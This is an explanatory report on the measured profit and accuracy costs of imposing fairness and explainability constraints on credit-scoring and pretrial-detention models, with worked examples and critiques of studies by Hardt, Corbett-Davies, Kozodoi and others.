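# Measured costs of constraining models for fairness and explainability

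## What the constraints are and how their cost is counted

Banks, courts, employers and online platforms use statistical models to predict what people will do, such as whether they will repay a loan, commit a crime while awaiting trial or click on an advertisement. Without constraints, a developer can build whichever model predicts best or earns most. A fairness constraint limits how far the model's decisions may differ between groups, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. An explainability constraint limits the developer to models that a person can understand, or at least requires the firm to give reasons for its decisions. Both can make predictions less accurate, cost the firm money or take up its time. Researchers in computer science, economics and law have tried to measure these effects in scattered studies.

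Many of the measurements come from lending, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids US firms to discriminate by race, sex, age and some other characteristics. Courts have read the Act to cover disparate impact, which is the disproportionate harm that a neutral-looking practice does to a protected group. A lender whose model has such an impact may have to look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the lender's legitimate need with smaller gaps between groups. How much of this still applies at federal level is in dispute. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from the regulation that implements the Act. In October 2026, two organisations sued the bureau over its rollback of that regulation, according to *Trump Administration Sued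 Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

### From a score to a decision

A credit model scores an applicant using what the lender knows about them, such as income, debts and payment history. In the simplest case, the score is an estimated probability of repayment. The lender picks a cut-off and approves everyone above it. A profit-seeking lender sets the cut-off according to how much it costs to approve someone who defaults and to reject someone who would have repaid. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) considered a lender who breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of repaying. For that lender, one default loses as much as about four and a half good loans earn (82/18).

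Accuracy is the share of applicants who are either approved and repay or refused and would have defaulted. It gives the same weight to approving a defaulter as to refusing a repayer, which no lender does. AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the model ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the ranking, not on the cut-off for approval. Profit is the total amount of money the lender gains or loses from its decisions.

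Firms use all of these measures. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people who work in or around US fair lending and found that teams variously tracked AUC, accuracy, a forecast in dollars, or the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the widest gap between the cumulative score distributions of repayers and defaulters. Firms also differed in how much performance they would give up. A few build thousands of candidate models and take the fairest one within 1–2% of the best performance. Others accept no loss, and one interviewee recalled modellers who would insist that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different".

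Whether a constraint appears to have a cost can depend on the measure used. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, tested eight fairness methods on seven sets of loan data. AUC and profit mostly ranked the models alike (a rank correlation of 0.80). But one method raised AUC by 0.82% over the unconstrained model while lowering profit by 10.60%, and another raised AUC by 0.37% while lowering profit by 4.28%.

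### The fairness rules

Write $A$ for an applicant's group (0 or 1), $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay, and $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval. Equal approval rates, which the literature also calls independence or demographic parity, means that the lender approves the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

Lenders usually track disparities in approvals between groups with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. A ratio below 0.8 or 0.9 usually prompts a review.

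The formula does not include repayment, and Hardt and colleagues object to the rule for that reason. A lender could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. When the groups repay at different rates, the rule also excludes a perfect model that approves everyone who would repay and nobody else. Kozodoi and colleagues also worry that the group with the lower repayment rate ends up with more defaults, which can hurt borrowers more than being refused a loan.

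Equal error rates (separation, or equalized odds) compares like with like. Among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would default:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

A model that predicts perfectly passes this test. But an ordinary model often predicts better for one group than for another, and to pass, the lender has to sort every group as poorly as the one it predicts worst. Equal opportunity is a weaker rule that keeps only the $y=1$ half of the test, so people who would repay must have the same chance of approval whatever their group. The lender can still use its better predictions for one group to screen out defaulters there, so this rule costs no more than equal error rates and usually less.

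### Simple models and explained models

An interpretable model is one that a person can follow in full, such as a scorecard that adds up points or a short set of if-then rules. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe building one as another constrained problem, in which the developer minimises prediction error plus a penalty for whatever makes the model hard to understand. With a post-hoc explanation, the firm keeps its complex model and afterwards produces a simplified account of it, such as a list of the inputs that most affected an applicant's score. The predictions stay the same, so no accuracy is lost. However, the explanation is not fully accurate, because a simplification that matched the complex model everywhere would make the complex model redundant.

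Rudin and colleagues deny that interpretable models are generally less accurate. On tabular data (rows of meaningful facts, as in a loan application), most methods predict about equally well, and a model that people can read is easier to debug. They grant that accuracy almost always falls as a model becomes very small. Their claim is about accuracy, though, and two about equally accurate models can still bring in different amounts of money.

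### Relative cost, with an example

The baseline model is the unconstrained model against which a constrained one is compared. The relative cost of a constraint is the share of baseline profit that it removes:

$$\text{relative cost} = \frac{\text{baseline profit} - \text{constrained profit}}{\text{baseline profit}}$$

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. A repaid loan earns the lender 200 dollars and a default loses it 800, so the lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. The model sorts applicants into a strong band, of whom 95% repay, and a weak band, of whom 45% do. Group A has 480 strong applicants (60% of the group) and group B has 100 (50%). With no constraint, the lender approves the strong applicants and refuses the weak ones. It makes 580 loans at an average profit of 150 dollars each, or 87,000 dollars in total.

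If the lender must approve both groups at the same rate, its cheapest option is to approve 20 weak applicants from group B, which raises that group's rate to 60%. Nine of them repay and earn the lender 1,800 dollars, while eleven default and cost it 8,800 dollars.

| Measure | Baseline | Equal approval rates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.82 | none |
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 78.0% | −0.2 points |
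| Profit (dollars) | 87,000 | 80,000 | −8.0% |

AUC stays the same because the lender changed the cut-off but not the ranking. Accuracy hardly changes because refusing all 20 weak applicants is right eleven times and approving all 20 is right nine times. Profit changes much more because each default loses four times what a repaid loan earns. The percentage loss also depends on the lender's starting profit, so a lender with thinner margins on its strong applicants would lose the same 7,000 dollars but report a higher relative cost.

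### Why a constrained model sometimes wins

On paper the relative cost can never be negative. Every model that satisfies the rule was already available to the unconstrained lender, so the best of the permitted models cannot beat the best of all models:

$$\max_{m \,\in\, \text{permitted}} \text{profit}(m) \;\le\; \max_{m \,\in\, \text{all}} \text{profit}(m)$$

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved that, for decisions such as bail, the best unconstrained policy applies a single cut-off to everyone, while the best policy under equal rates applies a separate cut-off to each group. Under mild conditions each of these optima is unique, so the cost is above zero whenever they differ.

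The inequality holds only if the baseline is the best model on the objective it was built for and the population it will be used on. Real baselines often don't meet this condition, and the constrained model sometimes performs better in published comparisons.

One cause is estimation error. The lender has a finite sample, often with few borrowers from some groups, so it cannot find the best model for all future applicants. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) shows that estimation can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even when the overall loss is slight. A constraint that happens to stop the developer from fitting noise may improve results on new applicants.

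A mismatch between the model's training objective and the lender's goal has the same effect. A model trained for accuracy will approve an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying, but the lender in the example loses money on such loans on average. Any constraint that kept these applicants out would raise profit above the baseline.

Model multiplicity is the existence of many different models with nearly the same accuracy on the same task. Two models can each be right about 80% of people but wrong about different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) applies this to the law, concluding that a less discriminatory model almost certainly exists unless a firm has by luck found the fairest of its equally accurate models. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses the same idea to argue that critics exaggerate how much courts give up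 for fairness. The argument is good, but it doesn't show how much fairer the alternative will be, and equally accurate models may not be equally profitable.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained models on public credit and housing data, changing only the random elements of training, to look for smaller gaps in approval rates. After about 60 models, each further attempt gained only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. Free improvements from retraining therefore run out quickly, although a firm can also try other changes, such as using different inputs.

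The trade-off frontier is the set of models whose fairness cannot be improved without losing profit or accuracy, and vice versa. A lender whose model is inside the frontier can gain some fairness without losing either, so a finding of zero cost may mainly reflect a weak baseline. The frontier also depends on what the law permits. US lenders commonly read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as ruling out different models for different groups, so a study that allows group-specific cut-offs will understate the cost to a lender who may not use them.

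How much loss a firm must accept is unsettled. Hays and colleagues note that the US housing department wrote in 2020 that firms need not bear "materially greater costs" for an alternative, and in 2023 that some added cost does not rule out an alternative. Firms are also inconsistent. One vendor asked Black and colleagues why a lender that lets a model degrade by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it should refuse the same loss for fairness.

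### The applicants nobody lent to

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so most studies of lending test their models on loans that an earlier model or loan officer had already approved.

The distortion can be large. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that repeatedly retrains its model on its own approved loans. When the model was tested on approved applicants, about 1.4% of the borrowers it selected seemed likely to default, but the figure was about 21% when it was tested on new applicants. They also had a rare set of real loans that a consumer lender had granted at random. Measured against those loans, AUC estimates that ignored rejected applicants were off by about 0.12, which is more than most of the differences between a constrained model and its baseline. Filling in probable outcomes for the rejected applicants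 cut the error to about 0.01.

Some of this error cancels when a study compares two models on the same data, but not where the models disagree about whom to approve. A fairness rule often works by approving people whom the old model refused. In the example, the lender's loss depends on a 45% repayment rate among 20 people of a kind it had never lent to. If 60% of them repaid, the relative cost would be 4.6% and accuracy would rise. If 30% did, the cost would be 11.5%. Studies understate the cost where loan officers turned people down for good reasons that never reached the data, because those people are riskier than they look. They overstate it where officers held one group to a stricter standard, since that group's rejected members are safer than they look.

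Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, examine what can be learned about the frontier when outcomes are missing for rejected applicants. If past approvals depended only on recorded characteristics, and everyone had some chance of approval, a researcher can estimate the frontier by giving more weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected. Without that assumption, the researcher can estimate only a range for the frontier. For some measures of accuracy and fairness, the data can still show that the current model is off the frontier. The researcher can then construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

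### Private cost and social cost

The 7,000 dollars in the example is a private cost, which falls on the lender, or on the investors who buy its loans and the partner banks that issue them. Social cost counts everyone's gains and losses. Nine people got loans that they repaid, while eleven got loans that they could not repay, and Kozodoi and colleagues note that such borrowers face debt and worse access to credit later. Part of the lender's loss is money that those eleven received and spent, so it is not all a loss to society. Calculating a total also requires a judgment about how heavily one group's losses should weigh against another's, which profit figures do not include.

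Who bears the cost of fairness differs by field. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* contrasts a mortgage lender, which pays for the fairness of its own model, with a court, where the "cost of fairness" is borne by the public because more released defendants go on to offend. Hardt and colleagues see it as an advantage of equal opportunity that the firm bears the losses from poor prediction, because the firm, unlike the applicants, can invest in predicting better. The measures of public cost are also narrow. The bail analysis by Corbett-Davies and colleagues counts crimes prevented and people detained but leaves out long-term effects.

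Two outcomes with nearly the same private cost can also affect applicants very differently. Suppose the example's two groups had 500 members each, with their shares of strong applicants unchanged. The cheapest way to equalise approval rates would then be to refuse 50 strong applicants from group A. The lender would lose 7,500 dollars, about the same as in the original example. Group B would gain no loans, and 50 people in group A would lose theirs, though nearly all of them would have repaid.

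## Credit scores and bail: the cost of changing only the cut-offs

The simplest way to impose a fairness rule is to leave the predictive model alone and change only the cut-off, with a different one for each group if the rule requires it. Two early studies, one on credit in 2016 and one on bail in 2017, estimated the resulting losses. Researchers still reuse their data and argue about their figures. Both studies used old records to simulate what would have happened if a lender or court had followed a rule perfectly, and neither observed a lender or court doing so.

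### Credit scores from 2003

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, for Asian, white, Hispanic and Black borrowers. They counted borrowers as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, which corresponds to an 18% default rate by this definition. They therefore assumed a lender who breaks even at an 82% chance of repayment.

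A lender that cares only about profit sets each group's cut-off at the score where 82% of that group repay. A race-blind lender uses one cut-off, at the score where 82% of all borrowers repay. To satisfy equal approval rates or equal opportunity, the lender adjusts each group's cut-off.

Equal error rates are harder to reach. One cut-off per group can equalise approval rates among people who repay or among people who default, but usually not both, so Hardt and colleagues gave each group two cut-offs. Applicants above the upper cut-off always get a loan, and those between the two are chosen by lottery.

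| Rule | Share of maximum profit kept | Relative cost against a single cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 99.3% | (baseline) |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 6.5% |
| Equal error rates | 80.2% | 19.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% | 29.7% |

Maximum profit is the profit from using the best cut-off for each group. In the last column, the baseline is the profit from the single cut-off, because US lenders generally may not set cut-offs by race. The choice of baseline makes little difference to these figures.

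With a single cut-off, Black borrowers who would have repaid qualified far less often than white or Asian ones. Requiring equal approval rates reversed this. Requiring equal error rates cost the lender more than twice as much as requiring equal opportunity, yet it made loans slightly harder to get for borrowers in every group who would have repaid. Some of the lender's lost profit therefore did not benefit these borrowers.

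### Why stricter rules cost more

An example with three score bands shows where the differences come from. As before, a repaid loan earns the lender 200 dollars and a default loses it 800. Group A has 8,000 applicants and group B has 1,000. A given score means the same chance of repayment in both groups, but a larger share of group A's applicants have high scores.

| Band | Chance of repayment | Average profit per loan (dollars) | Group A | Group B |
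|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | +100 | 5,600 | 400 |
| Middle | 60% | −200 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Weak | 30% | −500 | 600 | 400 |

Without a constraint, the lender approves the strong band in both groups and earns $600,000. It approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B. Among people who would repay, it approves 80% in group A and 60% in group B.

To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender must approve 80% of group B's repayers as well. Approving group B's whole middle band does this exactly. Of those 200 people, 120 repay and 80 default, so the lender loses $40,000, or 6.7% of its profit.

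Equal error rates also require the lender to approve the same share of defaulters in each group. It now approves 33% of group A's defaulters and 30% of group B's. The cheapest way to close the gap is to sort group B's applicants less accurately than it could, by turning away 12 people from the middle band and approving 24 from the weak band. The same number of people repay, but 12 more default. The total cost rises 8.3% to 49,600 dollars.

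To equalize approval rates, the lender must approve 70% of group B. After approving everyone in the middle band, it still needs 100 more people, who can only come from the weak band. The first 200 extra loans lost 200 dollars each and the next 100 lost 500 each, for a total cost of 90,000 dollars, or 15%. The last third of the extra loans therefore caused more than half of the loss. Each additional approval costs more as a rule pushes the lender further below its break-even point.

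If both groups had the same spread of scores, a single cut-off would satisfy all three rules without any trade-off. But when Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at very high risk, a single cut-off still led to different results for the two groups.

### Pretrial release in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues assumed that a court deciding whom to detain before trial weighs violent crimes prevented against people detained. If $p$ is the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime when released, and $c$ is the harm of one detention measured in violent crimes, detaining that defendant has an expected net benefit of $p - c$. The court should therefore detain everyone whose $p$ exceeds $c$, whatever their race.

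Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested this on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, using records compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. COMPAS, a commercial program that many US courts use, had already scored these defendants for risk. The researchers trained their own model, which did not use race, to predict an arrest for violent crime within two years. It performed slightly better than COMPAS (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73). Every rule had to detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk, so a fairness rule could change who was detained but not how many.

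| Rule | Detainees who were low-risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would commit no violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

Low-risk detainees are those a single cut-off would have released. The rise in crime is measured against the crime that released defendants would have committed under that cut-off, not against the county's total crime. The third rule has smaller effects on both measures partly because it is less strict. The more characteristics a court accepts as legitimate grounds for detention, the weaker this rule becomes, and if the court accepts all of them, the rule has no effect.

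A single risk cut-off detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Equalising the rates at 30% would mean releasing the least risky of the detained Black defendants and jailing the riskiest of the released white ones. For every 1,000 defendants, this would put 51 low-risk people in jail in place of 51 riskier ones. It would harm low-risk white defendants and the victims of the additional crimes. But the single cut-off also harms people, since it detained 32% of the Black defendants who went on to commit no violent crime, compared with 14% of the white ones.

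*Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) studied decision-makers who must use one cut-off for everyone and cannot exceed a fixed capacity. In over 80% of the configurations tested, the capacity limit alone determined the cut-off, regardless of the weight given to fairness. A court with a single cut-off and a fixed detention rate would have to find other ways to make its decisions fairer. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest options such as collecting better data, detaining fewer people from every group, or replacing jail with community supervision so that mistakes do less harm.

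### Do arrests measure crime?

The 9% figure depends on the assumption that arrests show who committed violent crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* rejects this assumption, arguing that rearrest data exaggerate racial differences in risk and that models like COMPAS amplify the bias. If so, a fairness rule can correct for the distorted data, and the apparent loss of accuracy may not be real.

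Corbett-Davies and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They agreed that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could make white defendants look safer than they are. But they predicted arrests for violent crime, which they considered less prone to this bias than arrests for minor offences. They cited research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violence matched victims' reports and offenders' own accounts.

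So the objection is stronger against scores that predict any rearrest than against the Broward County estimates. Those estimates could still be too high, since even a modest bias in violent arrests would mean that some of the "riskier" defendants were no riskier than the people who replaced them. But *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* itself notes that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes, so nobody can show that the true cost is zero either.

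### How much a default costs

The credit estimates depend heavily on the assumed loss from a default. If each default cost the lender in the example $400 instead of $800, equal approval rates would reduce profit by 3.6% instead of 15%, even though the lender would approve the same people in both cases.

Hardt and colleagues also defined default broadly, counting anyone who fell behind on any account as a loss to the lender, even if that person would have repaid this lender's loan. They note that an 18% default rate on any account corresponds to only about 2% on a new loan, and that they chose the broader measure because it better illustrates the difference between equal error rates and equal opportunity. The 30% loss under equal approval rates is therefore not an estimate of what a real lender would have lost. The order of the rules is more informative than the size of the gaps between them,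 though other data could change the order too.

Later studies that measure accuracy instead of profit report much smaller losses. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) applies a different rule to the Black and white borrowers in the same data. The repayment rate among approved applicants must be the same for both groups, and so must the rate among refused applicants. Accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. Changing only the cut-offs could not satisfy this rule for white borrowers.

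A fairness rule can reduce accuracy more than another rule while doing less about the disparity a firm is worried about. In a loan example in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025), requiring equal error rates reduced accuracy from a possible 83.3% to about 79.5%, and still left an average gap of 25,384 dollars between the amounts that the two groups received. A rule that directly equalised the amounts reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

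### When scores are less accurate for some groups

In the example, a score meant the same thing in both groups, but in the 2003 data, scores predicted repayment best for white borrowers. Fallah and colleagues also cite evidence that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. When a score is noisy, good borrowers are hard to tell apart from bad ones, so a lender that has to approve more borrowers takes on more defaults. Part of the measured cost of fairness therefore comes from poor prediction, and better data could reduce it.

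Using a single cut-off reduced profit by only 0.7%, but that is weak evidence that the scores worked about equally well for everyone. Applicants near the break-even point earn or lose the lender very little on average, so the lender can set a group's cut-off somewhat wrong without much effect on profit.

Scores can also be too low for a whole group. If group B's middle band actually repaid 80% of the time rather than 60%, approving those 200 people would cost nothing, and equal approval rates would cost 8.3% of profit instead of 15%.

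### What happens to the borrowers

Both early studies also treat people as a fixed pool whose risk does not respond to the decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, dropped this assumption for the Black and white borrowers in the 2003 data. They supposed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and that defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower with repayment probability $p$ then expects a change of

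$$75p - 150(1-p)$$

which is positive if $p$ is above two thirds.

The first case was a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, and so breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying. With no fairness constraint, such a bank maximises profit by lending only to people whose scores will rise on average. Requiring equal approval rates made it lend to so many Black borrowers with poor prospects that the group's average score fell. Under equal opportunity, the average changed by about as much as it did with no constraint. When a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates no longer lowered the average. That bank breaks even only at 91%, so it approves fewer white borrowers, and the approval rate for Black borrowers doesn't have to be as high to match.

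If the same score changes are applied to the example above, group B's average score rises by 21 points with no constraint, 18 under equal opportunity and about 10 under equal approval rates. Requiring equal approval rates therefore costs the lender the most and raises group B's scores the least, although more people in the group get loans.

However, score changes are a narrow measure of welfare. Liu and colleagues assumed that being refused has no effect on a person's score, and an average score does not measure what borrowers do with the money. Their result also weakens if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness, because the bank then lends too little to begin with and a fairness rule helps in more cases.

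In this model, people with a repayment probability between 67% and 80% gain from a loan on average, although the bank loses money on them. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that a bank could decide how much profit it will give up, then choose the cut-off that raises the disadvantaged group's scores the most. Lenders would need a good forecast of how loans affect borrowers, which they may not have. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) argues more broadly that common fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off.

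Changes in the pool of applicants can also lower the lender's cost. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, considered a lender that meets the same people again after its first decisions have changed their scores. A loan at the break-even point earns the lender nothing at first. But under the score changes that Liu and colleagues assumed, a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average and is a better customer next time. Later profits can therefore make up for the loss from lending slightly below the break-even point.

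Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the FICO data, counting the lender's gains and losses only on the loans it made. For policies that gave fairness a small weight, they found a fairer policy that did not increase the lender's losses. This reverses the usual trade-off, but only for modest amounts of fairness and only if borrowers return to the lender that took the risk on them. If the rule lets the lender approve fewer people from the advantaged group, its gains on one group must also outweigh its losses on the other.

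They also warn that if a lender measures its results by how many borrowers it misclassifies, rather than by how much money it makes or loses, those results can improve because its loans have damaged borrowers' finances. People who are very unlikely to repay are easy to classify correctly.

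## Fairness methods tested on loan data and in public services

Besides changing the cut-offs, a lender can change the training data or the way the model learns. These changes may cost the lender less because the model can adapt to the fairness rule during training. Kozodoi and colleagues tested eight methods, covering all three kinds, on seven sets of loan data with 1,000 to 307,511 borrowers each. The protected group was applicants under 25, who made up 2% to 20% of the data, depending on the set.

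### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

Two of the methods change the data. One, reweighting, makes age and repayment look unrelated. Suppose 800 of 1,000 past borrowers repaid, and 200 of the 1,000 were under 25. If age made no difference, 160 of the young borrowers would have repaid. If only 140 did, each of those 140 gets a weight of 160/140, or 1.14, while each of the 60 young defaulters gets 40/60, or 0.67. The lender then draws a new training set in which borrowers with higher weights appear more often.

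The disparate impact remover adjusts inputs such as income so that both age groups have the same distribution, while keeping each person's rank within their own group. For example, a 23-year-old with the median income for under-25s gets the same adjusted income as a 50-year-old with the median income for older applicants.

Three methods change the training. A model normally learns by minimising its prediction error $L$. The prejudice remover adds a penalty that depends on how closely the predictions are related to age:

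$$\min \; L + \eta \sum_{\hat{Y},\,A} P(\hat{Y},A)\,\ln\frac{P(\hat{Y},A)}{P(\hat{Y})\,P(A)}$$

If predictions and age are unrelated, every logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. The developer sets $\eta$, the weight on fairness. Adversarial debiasing trains two neural networks together. One predicts repayment, and the other uses that prediction and the true outcome to predict the applicant's age group. Training rewards the first network for accurate predictions and for the second network's errors. The meta fair algorithm uses a limit instead of a penalty. The developer picks a fairness measure, and its value for one group must be at least a set fraction of its value for the other.

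The remaining methods change the decisions of a finished model. With reject option classification, the lender approves young applicants and refuses older ones when their scores are close to even odds. The equalized odds processor, developed by Hardt and colleagues, adjusts each group's decisions until the error rates match. Platt scaling converts scores into repayment probabilities separately for each group, so that a score of 70% means a 70% chance of repayment in both groups.

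Methods that change decisions are the easiest to add to an existing system, whereas a new model might need a regulator's approval. But all three of these methods treat applicants differently by group, and US lenders commonly read the law as forbidding that.

### How the study counts profit

Kozodoi and colleagues calculated profit per euro of lending. Their formula is equivalent to

$$\text{profit} = C\,(R_{\text{approved}} - R_{\text{refused}}) - B\,D_{\text{approved}}$$

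Here $R_{\text{approved}}$ is the share of all applicants who get a loan and repay it, $R_{\text{refused}}$ is the share who would have repaid but get no loan, and $D_{\text{approved}}$ is the share who get a loan and default. The return on a repaid loan, $C$, is 0.2664. The loss on a default, $B$, averages 0.275. The lender has a 55% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing the whole loan, and otherwise loses a random fraction of it.

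So a default costs this lender about as much as a repaid loan earns. On financial grounds alone, it should lend to anyone with more than a 51% chance of repaying, whereas the lender in Hardt and colleagues' study needed an 82% chance.

The formula also subtracts what the lender would have earned from refused applicants who would have repaid, which makes percentage losses look larger. Suppose that 100 people each ask for 100 euros, all of them would repay, and the lender approves 60. The lender earns about 1,600 euros, but the formula gives a profit of 533. A loss of 100 euros is then 19% of profit instead of 6%.

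A more serious problem is that the baseline was far from the most profitable policy available. If the lender approved everyone, $R_{\text{refused}}$ would be zero. On the German data, where 30% of borrowers defaulted, the formula would then give a profit of about 10 cents per euro, compared with 4.9 cents for the unconstrained models. By the same calculation, approving everyone would have been more profitable on all seven data sets. The original lenders had in fact approved all of these borrowers. The study's percentages are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating what a real lender would lose.

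### What the eight methods cost

The study measures fairness mainly by how far the groups' error rates differ. The measure averages the gap in approval rates between young and older people who would repay and the corresponding gap among those who would default. If both gaps are 20 percentage points in the same direction, the measure is 0.2.

| Method | What it changes | Reported change in profit | Change calculated from the appendix | Data sets where it beat the baseline's profit | Reported change in error-rate gap |
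|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | Training | −4.28% | +7% | 5 of 7 | 9% narrower |
| Meta fair algorithm | Training | −7.25% | −7% | 2 of 7 | 21% wider |
| Disparate impact remover | Data | −10.60% | −2% | 3 of 7 | 5% narrower |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | −13.90% | +1% | 6 of 7 | 3% narrower |
| Reweighting | Data | −23.04% | −16% | 2 of 7 | 61% narrower |
| Platt scaling | Decisions | −26.98% | −2% | 4 of 7 | 108% wider |
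| Reject option classification | Decisions | −30.71% | −20% | 1 of 7 | 75% narrower |
| Equalized odds processor | Decisions | −59.73% | −38% | 1 of 7 | 11% wider |

The appendix gives each method's average profit on each data set. The fourth column is the simple average of the seven percentage changes calculated from those figures. All eight methods look better by this calculation than in the reported averages, and the reason isn't clear from the published tables. The equalized odds processor is the most expensive and the prejudice remover the cheapest in both sets of averages, but the order of the other six differs.

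Part of the problem is that the baseline averages four learning algorithms: logistic regression, a neural network, and two that combine many decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting. Methods that change the data or the decisions use the same four, but each method that changes the training uses its own single algorithm. Its "cost of fairness" therefore includes any difference between that algorithm and the average of the four.

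On the Taiwanese data, this difference matters more than anything else. The prejudice remover earned 0.0882 per euro and the baseline 0.0643, a gain of 37%, but the error-rate gap was 0.09 in both cases, so greater fairness can't have caused the gain. The two other training methods earned almost the same as the prejudice remover. Even the disparate impact remover earned 20% more than the baseline, although both used the same four algorithms, so at least one of the four probably did badly on the original inputs.

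On the other six data sets, the prejudice remover's profit ranged from 6% below the baseline to 8% above it. The method clearly narrowed the gap on only three of the seven data sets. It did best on the largest, from the lender Home Credit, where the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.14 and profit rose by 1%. Kozodoi and colleagues chose $\eta$ and the other methods' settings to maximise profit, which may be why the prejudice remover changed so little.

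Only reweighting and reject option classification narrowed the average gap by more than half, and both were expensive. The equalized odds processor cost the most and still left a wider gap than the baseline. On the Taiwanese data, it lost money outright and the gap grew from 0.09 to 0.19. The adjustments that equalised error rates in one sample apparently did not carry over to new applicants. Platt scaling widened the gap on every data set. This is less surprising, because it aims for accurate scores in each group rather than equal error rates.

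### Reaching a gap of 0.2, or of zero

Kozodoi and colleagues also plotted a trade-off frontier for each data set. They report that reducing the error-rate gap to below 0.2 would cost a lender an average of 4.91% of profit, and closing it completely would cost more than 35%. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination "to a reasonable extent" while keeping most of their profit.

These figures use a different baseline, the most profitable single model on each data set, which avoids the problem of averaging four algorithms. But the researchers drew the frontier after seeing the test results. Each data set had over a hundred constrained models, counting every combination of method, algorithm and training sample, and the frontier includes only those that performed best in the test. A lender has to choose a model before knowing how its loans will perform, so it would probably do worse.

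A gap of 0.2 is also a loose target. A lender could approve 80% of older applicants who would repay and only 60% of young ones who would, and still be at the limit if the gap in approvals were the same among applicants who would default. On three of the seven data sets, the average unconstrained model already had a gap below 0.2, so a typical model needed no change to meet the target. These were the German data (0.198), the Taiwanese data (0.087) and GMSC, a set of 150,000 borrowers from a public data competition (0.143).

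A gap of zero also does not guarantee equal error rates. The measure adds the two differences before taking the absolute value, so they can cancel. If a lender's approval rate for young applicants was 10 percentage points lower than for older applicants among those who would repay, and 10 points higher among those who would default, the gap would be zero even though the lender made both kinds of error more often with young applicants. Equalizing error rates could therefore cost more than the frontier suggests.

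### Neutralising the input behind a gap

Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, tried a narrower repair, finding an input that causes the gap and neutralising it. They trained a decision tree on the 1,000 German loans, 310 of which went to women. The tree did not use sex, but its approval rates for men and women still differed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.02).

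They then gave every applicant the same value for one input, left the tree otherwise unchanged and repeated the test. If the difference was no longer statistically significant, that input was a candidate for neutralising. Six inputs qualified, including the purpose of the loan and whether the applicant had a telephone. Neutralising an input treats men and women identically, so it avoids the legal objection to group-specific decisions.

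Treating everyone as having no telephone lowered AUC only from 0.839 to 0.833. Deleting an input and retraining the tree was less reliable. Without the applicant's bank account status, AUC fell to 0.673. Without savings, loan purpose or credit history, the new tree still failed the test. Hurlin and colleagues explain that a retrained model tends to use other inputs related to the missing one. But the tree retrained without the telephone input passed the test, with an AUC of 0.838.

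The estimate of economic cost was a weighted sum of the two error rates, with more weight on lending to a defaulter than on refusing a good borrower. Averaged over 12 possible repairs, this cost rose by 11.5% to 14.5%, depending on the weight. But the best repair, which treated every loan as a loan for a new car, lowered it by 8.7%.

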